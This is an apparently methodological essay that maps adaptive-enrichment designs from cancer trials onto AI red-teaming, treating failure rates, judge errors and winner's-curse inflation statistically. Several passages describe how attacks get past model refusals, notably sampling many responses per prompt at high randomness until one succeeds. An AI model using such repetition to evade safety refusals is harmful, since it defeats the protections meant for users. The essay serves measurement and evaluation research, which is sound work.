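# Adaptive enrichment in AI red-teaming: finding the categories where a model fails most without overstating them

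## What adaptive enrichment is and how it carries over to red-teaming

In a clinical trial that uses adaptive enrichment, investigators look at early results and then recruit more of the patients who seem to benefit most. Much of the method's development comes from cancer medicine, where patients with the same diagnosis can have tumours that differ in their molecular biology and respond differently to the same drug. Red teams, who test AI models by trying to draw harmful output from them, face a similar problem. A model may refuse nearly every request about one kind of harm but comply fairly often with requests about another, and the team rarely knows beforehand which is which. Because the number of test prompts is limited, it makes sense to use more of them in the categories where the model fails more often. Trial statisticians have spent decades working out how this kind of selection changes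 the conclusions that results can support.

### The clinical design

A randomised trial assigns patients by chance to a new treatment or to a control, usually the standard treatment. If the groups' outcomes then differ by more than chance would produce, the difference can be attributed to the treatment. Thall (2021), in *Adaptive Enrichment Designs in Clinical Trials*, uses leukaemia as his model case. Patients receive either standard chemotherapy or the same chemotherapy plus a drug aimed at a particular mutation, and doctors record whether the cancer goes into complete remission within 42 days. The treatment effect is the difference in remission rates between the two groups. A subgroup is a set of patients who share a characteristic measured before treatment, such as carrying the mutation. The drug may help carriers a great deal without helping other patients at all.

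A trial needs more patients if it includes both those who respond to a drug and those who don't. Sokolova, Sokolov and Polson (2026), in *Some Bayesian Perspectives on Clinical Trials*, describe a blood-pressure trial that needs about 190 patients per group to detect a difference of 5 mmHg. Suppose the drug lowers blood pressure by 10 mmHg in half the patients and has no effect in the other half, for an average of 5 mmHg. The required number of patients is roughly inversely proportional to the square of the effect, so a trial that enrolled only the responsive half would need about 48 per group. But it is hard to know which half to enrol. The FDA's *E20 Adaptive Designs for Clinical Trials* (2025), a draft guideline from the US medicines regulator, warns that if the drug works in everyone, a narrow trial leaves the excluded patients without evidence and probably without the drug.

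An enrichment trial postpones that choice until it has some data. At an interim analysis, a planned look at the results during recruitment, the investigators estimate how likely the treatment is to work in each subgroup. Under the general rule given by Sokolova and colleagues, they then continue with all subgroups, restrict enrolment to those whose probability clears a preset threshold, or stop the trial because no subgroup looks promising enough. They choose the thresholds by simulation, so that the whole procedure rarely leads to approval of a useless drug. Setting the rule in advance matters because, under the FDA draft's definition, a design is adaptive only if the protocol lists the possible changes before the trial starts.

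PANDA's *Adaptive Population Enrichment (APE)*, part of an online guide to adaptive trials, describes the enrichment rule used in TAPPAS, a trial in a rare cancer called angiosarcoma. After about 120 patients, the investigators planned to calculate the chance of eventual success, both for all patients and for those with skin tumours. If that chance was below 30% overall but at least 50% in the skin subgroup, the next 160 patients would all come from the subgroup. Neither group looked promising. Patients on the new combination went a median of 4.2 months before their disease progressed or they died, against 4.3 months on the control, and the monitoring committee recommended stopping. The trial never used the enrichment step, which is a good result for a design of this kind.

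The best-known example, I-SPY 2, is much more elaborate and has different origins. Berry (2025), in *Adaptive Bayesian Clinical Trials*, traces it to "bandit" problems, named after slot machines, in which each choice earns something and gives the player information about the options. In 1952 the mathematician Herbert Robbins proposed keeping a treatment after a success and switching after a failure, and showed that this simple rule beat any rule that ignored the accumulating results. Berry wrote his 1971 dissertation on bandit problems and says he then failed for years to interest the people who ran trials.

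I-SPY 2, which Berry designed, ran from 2010 to 2022 and tested 23 experimental therapies given to breast cancer patients before surgery. The investigators used three tumour markers to sort patients into eight subtypes. They judged each therapy in up to ten "signatures", combinations of subtypes for which the drug might be approved. About 20% of patients received the control treatment. Every month the team recalculated each therapy's prospects and raised the odds of assigning it to patients in the subtypes where it was doing well. A therapy "graduated" when, in at least one signature, it reached an 85% predicted probability of beating the control in a hypothetical 300-patient follow-up trial (*Neoadjuvant T-DM1/pertuzumab and paclitaxel/trastuzumab/pertuzumab for HER2+ breast cancer*). Nine therapies graduated, and four of those later won marketing approval.

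The figures for one graduate, neratinib, show how much the allocation can affect a result. Across all 115 patients who received it, 37% had no invasive cancer left at surgery, against 20% on the control. Berry estimates that the neratinib figure would have been 27% if the trial had spread the drug evenly over the subtypes. By that estimate, 7 points of the 17-point gap came from the drug and 10 came from giving it to the patients most likely to respond. This allocation benefited the patients, but it makes 37% a large overestimate of the drug's success rate in breast cancer generally.

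Berry also defined false positives leniently, counting a graduation as false only if nobody in the signature benefited. A broad signature could therefore graduate because the drug helped one subtype within it. Similarly, a broad category of harmful requests can look like a general weakness because the model fails on one type of request within it.

Despite the attention I-SPY 2 has received, enrichment designs are still uncommon in practice, according to PANDA. The usual version, which Shao, Gong and colleagues (2026) call "pick-the-winner" in *A Unified Adaptive Enrichment Design for Power Enhancement*, enrols only the subgroup with the best interim result. A known weakness is that when two subgroups have similar results, the choice between them depends on luck. The paper proposes shifting enrolment gradually, with a penalty for moving far from the original mix of patients.

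### Red-teaming as sampling

Red-teaming began mostly as a search for examples, and a single failure was a useful finding. Teams now also report failure rates, a practice that *Comparison requires valid measurement* (Chouldechova, Cooper and colleagues, 2026) formalizes. A tester draws prompts from a distribution of harmful goals, the model responds, and a judge (a person or another model) marks whether each attack succeeded. The fraction that succeeded estimates the probability of success in a wider population of prompts. The paper compares this with medicine. If 65% of patients in a study survive three years on a new treatment and 40% do on the old one, calling the new treatment better extends that result to patients who were not in the study. Likewise, if a model fails on four of 50 fraud prompts, calling it weak on fraud extends that result to prompts that nobody has sent yet.

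In what follows, a failure is a response that the judge scores as breaching the policy under test. A category is a subgroup of test prompts, usually one kind of harmful request, and its prompt population is the defined source from which the team draws them. The failure rate is the probability of a failure on a prompt drawn from that source. The parts of a trial then line up with the parts of a campaign like this:

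| Clinical trial | Red-team campaign |
|---|---|
| Patient | Prompt |
| Patient subgroup | Category |
| Patient's outcome | Judge's verdict on the response |
| Treatment effect, compared with control | Failure rate, compared with a threshold |
| Interim analysis | Count of failures after the first batch |
| Enrolment | Prompt budget |

Enrichment means giving more of the remaining sample to subgroups selected based on earlier results. Red teams already do this. *CART* (2026), an automated red-teaming system, scans each risk category once to build a first profile and later returns to the categories with recent failures or high scores. Steering the sampling this way is easy to build, but it is harder to turn the resulting counts into a defensible statement about a category.

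### Where the parallel breaks

Most red-teaming campaigns have no control arm. The team tests only one model, so it has to compare the failure rate with a fixed number, the threshold rate, which a category must exceed to be called a weak spot. If a trial happens to recruit unusually sick patients, both groups do worse, and the difference between them may remain. A red team that happens to write unusually harsh prompts gets a higher failure rate and has no second group to offset the increase. *What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove* (Kaur, 2026) explains that a harm rate depends on the model, the method of eliciting harm, the scoring rule, the threat model and the sampling protocol, and that a change in any of the last four changes the rate even if the model stays the same. A team that runs two versions of a model on the same prompts does have a comparison group, which makes its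 test more like a trial.

The team also writes the population of prompts it samples from. In a clinical trial, the patients exist before anyone plans the trial, and the investigators cannot make the disease more severe. A red team can raise a category's failure rate from 1% to 10% in an afternoon by writing harder prompts, and both rates would be correct for their own prompt populations.

Red-teaming can adapt faster than a clinical trial because its results arrive sooner. Both the FDA draft and PANDA warn that adaptive designs work poorly when patients enrol faster than results arrive, because the trial is nearly full before there are results to act on. I-SPY 2 needed a statistical model of tumour shrinkage to predict the outcomes of patients who had not yet reached surgery. An automated judge can return a verdict almost at once, so a red team can in principle shift its budget after every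 prompt. But checking the results more often also gives the team more chances to be misled by a lucky run.

New prompts are also easier to get than new patients. Because patients are scarce, trials usually combine the data from before and after the interim analysis, whereas a red team can often confirm a suspicion entirely on fresh prompts. A red team can also send the same prompt again, since a model may answer differently the second time, but 450 runs of one prompt provide very little information about the rest of the category.

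The difference between clinical trials and red-teaming that is most likely to cause trouble is that red-teamers can easily add categories midway through testing. Under the FDA draft, investigators should name the candidate populations in advance, and developing a new biomarker takes real work. A tester who notices that several failures have something in common can define a new category around them within minutes. The pattern may well be real, but it has to be tested on new prompts, because the failures that suggested the category can't also be used to test it.

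### A shared campaign and the terms of testing

The running example is an invented campaign with 12 categories, 2,400 prompts and a threshold rate of 2%. In stage one, the exploratory stage, the team sends 50 prompts to each category, 600 in all. It then selects the four categories with the most failures and, in stage two, sends 450 fresh prompts to each, 1,800 in all. Category A has the most failures at both stages, with 4 in 50 at stage one and 18 in 450 at stage two. Its observed rate falls from 8% to 4%. The winner's curse, which is the upward bias in an estimate singled out because it was high, produces this kind of drop.

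A statistical test starts from a null hypothesis, a default assumption that the data might rule out. For category A, the null hypothesis is that its failure rate is 2% or lower.

The p-value is the probability of a result at least as extreme as the one observed if the null hypothesis is true. If category A's failure rate were exactly 2%, 50 prompts would produce four or more failures about 1.8% of the time. People often misread that figure as the probability that category A is harmless.

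Power is the probability that a test detects a real effect of a given size. If a category with a true failure rate of 4% is tested alone, with at most a 5% chance of a false alarm, the 200 prompts it would get from an even split of the budget give a power of about 55%, and the 450 prompts of stage two give about 80%. This is the statistical case for enrichment, though the 80% applies only to a category that has already been selected as one of the final four. Thall uses "generalised power" for the probability of selecting the right subgroup and then confirming it, which is lower than the power of the final test alone.

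When a team runs many tests, the family-wise error rate is the probability that it makes at least one false claim. Suppose all 12 categories had a failure rate of exactly 2%, and the team called any category with four or more failures in 50 a weak spot. The chance of a false claim would be only 1.8% for each category, but the chance of at least one in the whole campaign would be about 19%. The false discovery rate is the expected share of the team's claims that are false. A team that holds it at 10% accepts that, on average, up to a tenth of the weak spots it reports may have failure rates that don't exceed the threshold.

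Standard formulas for these quantities assume that nobody changed the plan in response to the data. According to the FDA draft, if a trial adjusts its sample size after seeing an interim effect, an analysis that ignores the adjustment can more than double the probability of a false positive.

### Three goals, three allocations

In a trial, enrichment can help the participants themselves, which was a large part of Berry's motive. Prompts can't benefit in this way, so a red team needs some other reason to shift its budget. There are at least three, and they lead to different ways of dividing it.

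If the team wants to find the worst category, it has to tell the top candidates apart. The prompts should therefore go to the category that currently looks worst and the ones closest to it, while clearly safer categories drop out. The shared campaign roughly follows this plan, with four finalists that each get the same number of prompts.

A team that wants to collect as many failures as possible, perhaps to repair the model, should concentrate its prompts where it has found failures most often. After stage one it might send all 1,800 remaining prompts to category A. It would then learn nothing more about the other eleven categories, and its failure count would not measure how often the model fails. The gains can be large when the budget is small. In *Risk-Aware Adaptive Evaluation* (2026), an adaptive strategy with 50 trials from a pool of 824 found 3.46 times as many failures, weighted by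 their impact, as an even allocation did. The advantage shrank as the budget grew, since a team that can run most of the pool will find most of the failures anyway.

Estimating the overall failure rate is a separate task, and *Prioritizing Repeated LLM Evaluation for Hidden Failure Discovery* (2026) makes the same distinction between allocating tests to measure performance and allocating them to discover failures that a first pass missed. An overall rate needs enough prompts in every category to support that category's share of the average, but enrichment takes prompts away from most categories. Suppose the four selected categories have a true failure rate of 4% and the other eight 1%, so that the average over the 12 categories is 2%. If the campaign sends 2,000 of its 2,400 prompts to the four selected categories, it should expect about 84 failures, a pooled rate of 3.5%. This is the same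 problem as in the neratinib example. The team can remove most of the distortion by computing a rate for each category and averaging the 12 rates, but eight of those rates rest on only 50 prompts each. The standard error of the average, the typical size of its sampling error, is about 0.36 percentage points, against 0.28 for an even split of the same budget. A team that wants an overall rate as well as a list of the worst categories would therefore do better to set aside part of its prompts for an even sample, or one weighted by real use, and keep that part out of the enrichment.

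## Fixing the categories, prompts, judge and threshold before testing

Before it sends the first prompt, a red team that plans to move its budget towards the worst categories should write down its list of categories, the source of prompts for each one, the number of attempts per prompt, the judge and the threshold failure rate that would make a category bad. Any one of these choices can change a failure rate by more than the gap between 2% and 4% that matters in the shared campaign. A team that makes them after seeing results can easily, and in good faith, favour the pattern it has already noticed.

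### When two failure rates can be compared

Chouldechova and colleagues set two conditions for comparing attack success rates, the usual name for failure rates in red-teaming papers. The rates must estimate quantities that make sense to compare (conceptual coherence), and each must measure its own quantity accurately (measurement validity). To define the quantity, a team has to state its scoring rule, its prompt population and how it combines several attempts into one result. A larger sample doesn't fix a comparison that fails either condition, because it only gives a more precise estimate of the wrong thing.

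Chouldechova and colleagues cite a study by Huang and colleagues as an example of an apples-to-oranges comparison. The study reported 89% success for a new attack method on a Llama 2 model and 31% for an older method. For each prompt, the new method generated 392 responses, eight under each of 49 text-generation settings, and a scoring model picked the most promising one. The older method generated only one response per prompt. If each response has a 1% chance of succeeding, at least one of 392 will succeed 98% of the time. Chouldechova and colleagues liken this to comparing two-year survival on one treatment with three-year survival on another.

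They also tested repetition without any attack method by sending 160 plain harmful requests to a small Llama 2 model 50 times each, and 83% of the requests succeeded at least once. An earlier study had reported 31% for the same requests and model with one response each, and most of the elaborate attacks in that study scored below 60% on this model. The figures are only roughly comparable because the two studies used different judges and the repeated runs used a very high randomness setting. Even so, repeated attempts may explain much of the success that appears to come from clever attacks.

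The number of attempts per prompt can also distort a comparison between categories. Suppose every prompt in one category has a 2% chance of failure on each attempt, while in another category 2% of the prompts always fail and the rest never do. With one attempt per prompt, both categories have a failure rate of 2%. If the team makes ten attempts and counts a prompt as failed when any of them fails, the rate rises to 18% in the first category and stays at 2% in the second. Either rule is legitimate, but the team has to use the same one for every category and choose a threshold that suits it. In OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026), the safety report published with that model, the attacker has a stated budget of n attempts, and the model passes only if it avoids unsafe assistance in all of them. The shared campaign makes one attempt per prompt, which leaves more of its budget for different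 prompts.

### Categories and the difficulty of their prompts

Enrichment depends on comparing categories, and the comparison can mislead if some categories have harder prompts than others. Chouldechova and colleagues point out that developers of test sets have no principled way to make prompts equally hard across kinds of harm, and often don't try, so one category may get the equivalent of a novice test and another a graduate-level one.

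Suppose a model complies with 1% of blunt requests and 7% of indirect ones, whether they concern fraud or weapons. If half the fraud prompts are indirect, the failure rate for fraud is 4%. If only a tenth of the weapons prompts are indirect, the rate for weapons is 1.6%. With a 2% threshold, fraud counts as a weak spot and weapons doesn't, although the model treats the two subjects identically. Sending 450 more fraud prompts from the same source would confirm the 4%, but it wouldn't show that the model is worse at handling fraud.

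Chouldechova and colleagues describe one situation in which failure rates can be compared across categories. If each category's prompts are a sample of the harmful requests that real users send, a higher rate means that the model misbehaves more often on that subject in actual use. Teams without access to user traffic can build every category from the same mix of blunt and indirect, short and long requests, which makes the categories more alike but doesn't guarantee equal difficulty. A more modest option is to claim only that a category exceeds the threshold for its stated prompt population, without ranking the categories. But selecting the four categories with the most failures already ranks them, so the stage-two budget will tend to go to the categories with the most inventive prompt writers.

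Some prompts don't ask for anything forbidden. Chouldechova and colleagues examined ten supposedly harmful prompts from an earlier study's political activities category and found that complying would clearly violate the developer's policy in one case, arguably in seven and not in two. The earlier study's adult-content prompts included a request for tips on using dating apps. That study had reported success rates of 80% to 94% in some categories before anyone applied an attack. A reviewer can catch most of these prompts before testing by asking whether a fully compliant answer to each would breach the policy.

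Each category's prompt source must also be able to supply both stages, because any of the 12 categories might be selected and need 500 prompts in all. If the team writes the first 50 by hand and later has a model generate the rest, a fall like category A's from 8% to 4% could come from the change of source as well as from the winner's curse. It is safer to fix the source or the generating procedure at the start and draw both batches from it at random.

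Narrower categories isolate weak spots better but leave fewer prompts for each category. Suppose a fraud category contains four kinds of request in equal numbers, and the model fails on 8% of one kind and on none of the others. The category's failure rate is exactly 2%, so even a perfect test would not identify it as a weak spot. Splitting each of the 12 categories into four would isolate the bad kind, but the 600 prompts of stage one would have to cover 48 categories. With 12 prompts each, a category with an 8% failure rate would show no failures 37% of the time. A reasonable compromise is to keep the 12 categories and label each prompt in advance with its kind, so that the team can later see where failures cluster and treat those clusters as leads. Categories that testers invent during the search need stricter error control than those on the original list.

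### Prompts that share a template

Red teams often write one framing, or template, and fill it with many specific requests. A model that falls for the framing once will probably fall for it again, so ten prompts from one template carry less information than ten unrelated prompts. Survey statisticians have the same difficulty when they interview several people from one household. They measure the loss with the design effect:

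design effect = 1 + (m − 1) × ρ

Here m is the number of prompts per template, and ρ (rho) is the correlation between results from the same template. ρ is 0 if sharing a template makes no difference and 1 if every prompt from a template gives the same result. Dividing the number of prompts by the design effect gives the effective sample size, the number of independent prompts that would give the same precision. If 450 prompts come from 45 templates with ten prompts each, and ρ is 0.2, the design effect is 2.8 and the effective sample size is about 161. If the 450 prompts come from 225 templates with two prompts each, the design effect falls to 1.2 and the effective sample size rises to 375.

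Ignoring the overlap also produces false claims. With 450 independent prompts, a category needs at least 15 failures to test as above the 2% threshold at the 5% level, and a category with a true failure rate of exactly 2% reaches 15 about 4% of the time. Suppose instead that the 450 prompts come from 45 templates, each of which works on the model every time or never, and that 2% of the templates in the population work. The category's failure rate is still 2%, but each working template adds ten failures, so two are enough to reach 15, and the chance of drawing two or more is about 23%.

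The September 2026 system card for Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.1 describes a test with this structure. It covers influence operations, such as building networks of fake personas, with 16 scenarios and ten simulated conversations per scenario. If ρ were 0.2, those 160 conversations would give about as much information as 57 independent ones, and if it were 0.5, about 29. A team can estimate ρ from its own results if it records which template each prompt came from. The estimate will be imprecise if there are only a handful of failures, so writing more templates is the better protection.

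### What the judge counts as a failure

The judge decides which responses count as failures, so the measured failure rate can differ from the true rate, which is the share of responses that breach the team's written policy. Many teams don't write a policy. *What Counts as Attack Success?* (Wan, Alvarado Garcia and colleagues, 2026) reviewed 76 red-teaming papers and found that only five developed their own definition of harm, while 23 gave none. Most of the others borrowed a definition from earlier work or left the definition to the judging model.

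The researchers then applied eight automated judges to the same responses from two older Llama models. For one of the two attacks they used, the first author labelled all 1,040 responses by hand and found 48 breaches, or 4.6%. The automated rates ranged from 1.9% to 7.7%, depending on the judge and the model. All eight judges cleared the same 918 responses and flagged the same ten. They split on the other 112, which contained 39 of the 48 breaches, so they agreed mostly on responses that weren't breaches.

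Some of the disagreements arise because judges define harm differently. When a model answered a request for fake news with an absurd story about pirates, two judges flagged the story for violence and two others treated it as parody. Some judges count any response that isn't a refusal as a failure, while others count only text that could plausibly cause harm. The scoring cutoff also affects the measured failure rate. One judge that graded responses from 1 to 5 reported a failure rate of 4.6% with a cutoff of 3, but 1.3% when only a 5 counted. A team should therefore record the judge's model version, instructions and cutoff along with the policy.

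Wan and colleagues give error counts for four of the judges, measured against the human labels:

| Judge | Breaches missed, of 48 | False alarms, of 992 | False-positive rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Matching of refusal phrases | 7 | 27 | 2.7% |
| Llama Guard 3 | 3 | 20 | 2.0% |
| HarmBench classifier | 21 | 6 | 0.6% |
| OpenAI Moderation | 35 | 45 | 4.5% |

The false-positive rate is the share of harmless responses that a judge flags. At these rates, three of the four judges would report a failure rate of 2% or more in a category with no breaches. One person assigned the labels, and Wan and colleagues treat them as a reference point instead of the truth. Still, a 2% threshold leaves little room for errors of this size.

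The errors are also concentrated in particular subjects. On one of the models, the HarmBench classifier missed 16 breaches, 14 of them in responses to misinformation requests. OpenAI Moderation wrongly flagged 34 of the same model's responses, and 32 of those were refusals, mostly of requests about bombs or weapons. This judge processes the response without the request, so it can mistake a refusal that mentions a bomb for dangerous content. A campaign that relied on it would probably report a weakness on weapons when the model was correctly refusing.

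### How judge errors create a false weak spot

Chouldechova and colleagues give the formula that links the two rates:

measured rate = (true-positive rate × true rate) + (false-positive rate × (1 − true rate))

The true-positive rate is the share of real breaches that the judge catches. If two categories both have a true breach rate of 2% and the judge catches every breach, a false-positive rate of 1% in one category gives a measured breach rate of about 3%, while a false-positive rate of 5% in the other gives about 7%.

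Enrichment makes this worse. In stage one, the category measured at 7% has a 46% chance of reaching category A's four failures in 50, against 6% for the category measured at 3%, so it is much more likely to be selected. With 450 fresh prompts in stage two, it will almost certainly reach the 15 failures that put it above the threshold. The category measured at 3%, which has the more accurate judge, would also reach 15 failures more than a third of the time. Fresh prompts guard against a stage-one count that was high by chance, but not against errors the judge makes in both stages.

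A team that knows the judge's error rates in a category can reverse the formula by subtracting the false-positive rate from the measured rate and dividing by the true-positive rate minus the false-positive rate. Category A's measured rate at stage two is 4%. If the judge catches 90% of breaches and has a 1% false-positive rate, the corrected rate is 3.4%. With a 3% false-positive rate, it is 1.1%, below the threshold. The correction depends on accurate error rates, which are hard to measure. If a team checks 100 harmless responses and finds one false alarm, the 95% confidence interval for the false-positive rate runs from almost zero to about 5%.

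### Why some verdicts need a human check

*Best Arm Identification with LLM Judges and Limited Human Audits* (Ao, Chen and colleagues, 2026) proves that more automated verdicts can't solve the problem. An "arm" is one of the options in a bandit problem, and the best arm has the highest average outcome. If the outcome is a breach, the best arm is the category with the highest true breach rate, which a red team would call the worst category.

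The proof uses two situations that produce the same scores. There are two arms, and on each the judge gives a score of 0 or 1 with equal probability. In the first situation, the true averages are 0.6 for the first arm and 0.4 for the second; in the second situation, they are reversed. The scores have the same distribution in both, so collecting more of them can't show which situation holds. A selection rule that picks the first arm with probability p is wrong with probability 1 − p in the first situation and p in the second, so its error rate is at least 50% in one of them. Similarly, if a judge flags 4% of responses in both the fraud and weapons categories, the fraud flags might all be real and the weapons flags all false alarms, or the reverse, and the verdicts would look the same.

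The theorem applies when the judge's bias in each category is completely unknown. If a team has good evidence that the judge's false-positive rate is below 1% in every category, a measured difference of ten points is still evidence of a real difference. The evidence about the false-positive rate has to come from a source other than the judge.

Ao and colleagues propose having people audit some of the responses and using the audits to correct the average verdict:

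estimated rate = average of F + average of (A ÷ π) × (Y − F)

F is the judge's verdict on a response, Y is the human verdict, A is 1 if the team audited the response and 0 otherwise, and π is the probability that the team audits it. Dividing by π makes each audited response also represent similar ones the team didn't audit.

For example, suppose the judge flags 20 of 450 responses in some category. The team rereads all 20 and confirms 15. It also selects each of the other 430 for audit with a probability of one in ten, reads the 43 selected and finds one breach that the judge missed. The five false alarms subtract five from the count, and the missed breach adds ten because it had a one-in-ten chance of being read. The estimate is 25 in 450, or 5.6%, compared with 4.4% from the judge alone. If the team hadn't found the missed breach, the estimate would have been 15 in 450, or 3.3%. Measuring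 rare misses precisely requires reading many unflagged responses, which is a reason to choose a judge that seldom misses breaches and to remove its false alarms through the audit.

The method works only if the team records the audit probability for every response and never sets it to zero. A team that checks only flagged responses will find the judge's false alarms but none of its misses. The team can still audit more heavily where it expects the judge to be unreliable. In simulations by Ao and colleagues, where a human check cost 20 times as much as an automated verdict, auditing this way identified the best arm for about half the cost of auditing a flat 10%. The simulations used only synthetic data, so the saving with real judges may differ. Human verdicts can also be wrong. Wan and colleagues note that an annotator who can tell whether code would work may accept an invented claim about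 an unfamiliar country.

### Failure rates in recent system cards

Developers' published results by category show how much these choices change the results. The table converts the developers' scores for good responses into failure rates. Anthropic's figures are for Claude Fable 5.1 without a system prompt (the standing instructions that a product adds to a model). OpenAI's figures are for GPT-5.6 Sol and come from *GPT-5.6* (2026), an August system card.

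| Test | Category | Failure rate |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic, single requests | All 16 policy areas | 5.33% (± 0.73) |
| | Disordered eating | 4.31% (± 0.96) |
| | Suicide and self-harm | 0.70% (± 0.34) |
| | Child safety | 0.10% (± 0.15) |
| Anthropic, long conversations | Suicide and self-harm | 40% (± 14) |
| | Child safety | 16% (± 6) |
| OpenAI, difficult conversations | Gore | 23.5% |
| | Extremism | 9.4% |
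| | Sexual content | 8.6% |
| | Sexual content involving minors | 7.8% |
| | Self-harm | 6.6% |
| | Violent illicit behaviour | 4.1% |
| | Hate | 1.8% |
| | Nonviolent illicit behaviour | 0.3% |

The same Claude model's failure rate on suicide and self-harm is below 1% for single requests and 40% for long conversations in which a simulated user follows a planned strategy. With the system prompt of Anthropic's consumer app, the 40% falls to 6%. The written record should therefore also include the model's configuration. Anthropic grades long conversations with a different rubric for each risk area and warns that scores "should not be compared across categories". It deliberately grades responses to single requests conservatively to expose more kinds of failure, and says that many flagged responses about drugs actively discouraged drug use.

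Neither developer gives the number of prompts behind these rates. If Anthropic's ± 14 points is a 95% margin, it corresponds to about 47 independent conversations. The six models in OpenAI's table have only three different hate scores, which match zero, one and two failures in 57 prompts. The extremism scores would similarly fit 53 prompts. If there were 53 prompts, the 9.4% for extremism is five failures, with a 95% confidence interval from about 4% to 20%, and the order of the middle categories could easily change in a new sample. OpenAI also reports, without a sample size, that GPT-6 Astra refuses 91.5% of the requests in a set of cyber jailbreak tests, up from 59% for GPT-5.6 Sol.

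### Choosing the threshold rate

Error rates exceed 2% in six of the eight OpenAI categories, but that doesn't make all six weak spots, because OpenAI built the test around cases that its existing models handled badly and says the rates don't represent ordinary traffic. A 2% threshold would barely distinguish between categories in such a test, but it might be far too lenient for a sample of routine requests.

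The 2% threshold in the shared campaign is arbitrary, but a real team needs a reason for its figure. If the prompts resemble real use, the team can base the threshold on how much harm it will accept. In a category that receives 10,000 harmful requests a month, a 2% failure rate means 200 breaches a month. The team may accept that for crude jokes but not for weapons, so thresholds can differ between categories as long as each is fixed in advance. If the prompts are deliberately hard, an absolute failure rate is a poor measure of harm, and the previous model's failure rate on the same prompts is a better reference.

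A stricter threshold needs a larger sample and a better judge. The 450 prompts in stage two are enough to tell a 4% failure rate from 2% fairly reliably, but telling 0.2% from 0.1% equally well would take around 9,000. At a threshold of 0.1%, a judge that wrongly flags one harmless response in 200 would put every category above the threshold, so people would have to check every flagged response before the team counted it.

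## How searching for the worst category inflates its failure rate

A team can fix its categories, prompts, judge and threshold in advance, follow them exactly, and still overstate the failure rate of its worst category because of the winner's curse. The effect is easiest to see when no category is worse than the others, so suppose all 12 categories in the shared campaign have a true failure rate of exactly 2%.

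### Twelve categories with the same failure rate

With 50 independent prompts, the probability of exactly k failures in one category is

P(k) = C(50, k) × 0.02^k × 0.98^(50 − k)

where C(50, k) is the number of ways to choose k prompts from 50. This gives about 36% for no failures, 37% for one and 19% for two, which leaves about 8% for three or more. A category therefore stays below three failures with probability 0.922. All 12 stay below three with probability 0.922^12, or about 0.38, so at least one category reaches three failures with probability 0.62. The same calculation for other counts gives this table:

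| Failures in 50 | One category reaches this count | At least one of 12 does |
|---|---|---|
| 1 or more | 63.6% | 100.0% |
| 2 or more | 26.4% | 97.5% |
| 3 or more | 7.8% | 62.5% |
| 4 or more | 1.8% | 19.3% |
| 5 or more | 0.3% | 3.8% |
| 6 or more | 0.05% | 0.6% |

The average of a count equals the sum of the probabilities that it reaches 1, 2, 3 and so on. Adding up the right-hand column therefore gives the average highest count in stage one, which is about 2.84 failures in 50 prompts, or an observed rate of 5.7%. That is nearly three times the true rate, which is the same for every category.

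The four categories that go on to stage two have an average failure rate of 4.0% in stage one, twice the true rate. There is also a 99.6% chance that at least one category has no failures. A team that saw 6% in one category and 0% in another would naturally think that the model handles them differently.

Fresh prompts correct most of this. In stage two the four selected categories average 2% again, because selecting a category doesn't change how the model responds to it. But if the team then reports the highest of the four stage-two rates, that rate averages 2.7%. The winner's curse returns because the team has again picked the highest rate, but it is milder because there are fewer candidates and larger samples.

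Luck probably raised Category A's failure count in its first 50 prompts. If its true failure rate is the 4% observed in stage two, the probability of four or more failures in those prompts was only 14%.

Rankings of AI models have the same bias. *SOTA or Luck?* (Xu, Thomadsen and colleagues, 2026) estimated it for 14 benchmarks by repeatedly drawing small random samples of the tasks, re-ranking the models on each sample, and measuring how far the winner's score exceeded its score on the full set. After rescaling to the full number of tasks, the estimated inflation of the top score ranged from 0.09 to 3.86 percentage points. On SWE-bench Verified, a set of 500 software tasks, two of 173 models shared first place with 79.2%, and the estimated inflation was 0.9 points. The record on this benchmark rose 13 times in 2025, and seven of those rises were smaller than 0.9 points.

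Xu and colleagues also checked the correction by ranking the models on half of the tasks and rescoring them on the other half. The correction reduced the average error in the top score across the benchmarks from 2.38 points to 0.73. Keeping a benchmark private doesn't remove the bias, which comes from sampling error rather than from tuning models to the test.

The bias shrinks with the square root of the sample size. If the shared campaign split its whole budget evenly, with 200 prompts per category, the highest rate would average 3.7% instead of 5.7%, so quadrupling the prompts would roughly halve the excess over the true 2% rate. The bias is larger when categories have similar true rates. If one category failed 10% of the time and the other 11 failed 2%, the 10% category would have the highest rate in stage one about four times in five. The highest rate would then overstate its category's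 true rate by just under 2 points on average, compared with 3.7 points when all 12 true rates are equal.

### Four sources of inflation

The number of categories and the selection of a high result together produce the 5.7%. A campaign can add two more sources of inflation by stopping when a result looks bad and by redrawing its categories after seeing the failures. Separating these four sources is useful because each has its own remedy.

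The more categories a team tests, the higher the worst observed failure rate tends to be, even when every count is correct. Suppose each category has a true failure rate of 2% and the team makes 50 attempts in each. The chance that at least one category shows three or more failures is 8% with one category, 62% with 12, and 98% with 50. The highest observed rate averages 2% with one category, 5.7% with 12, and 7.5% with 50.

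Reporting a category only when its result is high inflates its failure rate, even if the team tests just one category. Suppose a team tests a category with 50 prompts and reports it only if three or more fail. If the true failure rate is 2%, the reported rate averages 6.5%. A true rate of 4% is reported as 7.3% on average, and a true rate of 8% as 9.4%. The rule exaggerates the lowest rate most, so the fourfold difference between 2% and 8% shrinks to about 1.4-fold in the report.

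Selection also distorts significance tests. Freidling, Zhao and Gao (2024), in *Selective Randomization Inference for Adaptive Experiments*, give the example of an enrichment trial that continues with only its patients at high genetic risk, after that group's early data favour the treatment. An ordinary test overstates the evidence because it compares those data with what chance would produce in an unselected group.

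**Stopping when a result looks bad.** Imagine a tester who keeps sending prompts to one category and stops at the first failure. If that takes N prompts, the observed rate is 1/N. Shin, Ramdas and Rinaldo (2019), in *Are sample means in multi-armed bandits positively or negatively biased?*, give the average of this rate when the true rate is μ:

average observed rate = μ × ln(1/μ) ÷ (1 − μ)

For a true rate of 2%, the observed rate averages 8%. The tester sends 50 prompts on average, and one failure in 50 is 2%, but early failures pull the average rate up far more than late ones pull it down. A failure on the fifth prompt gives 20%, 18 points too high, whereas a failure on the hundredth gives 1%, only one point too low. Stopping at the first failure is an extreme rule, but a 1968 result, which Shin and colleagues extend, shows that stopping once the observed rate crosses any upper limit set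 in advance also makes the rate too high on average. The shared campaign avoids this source of bias because both of its stages have a fixed size.

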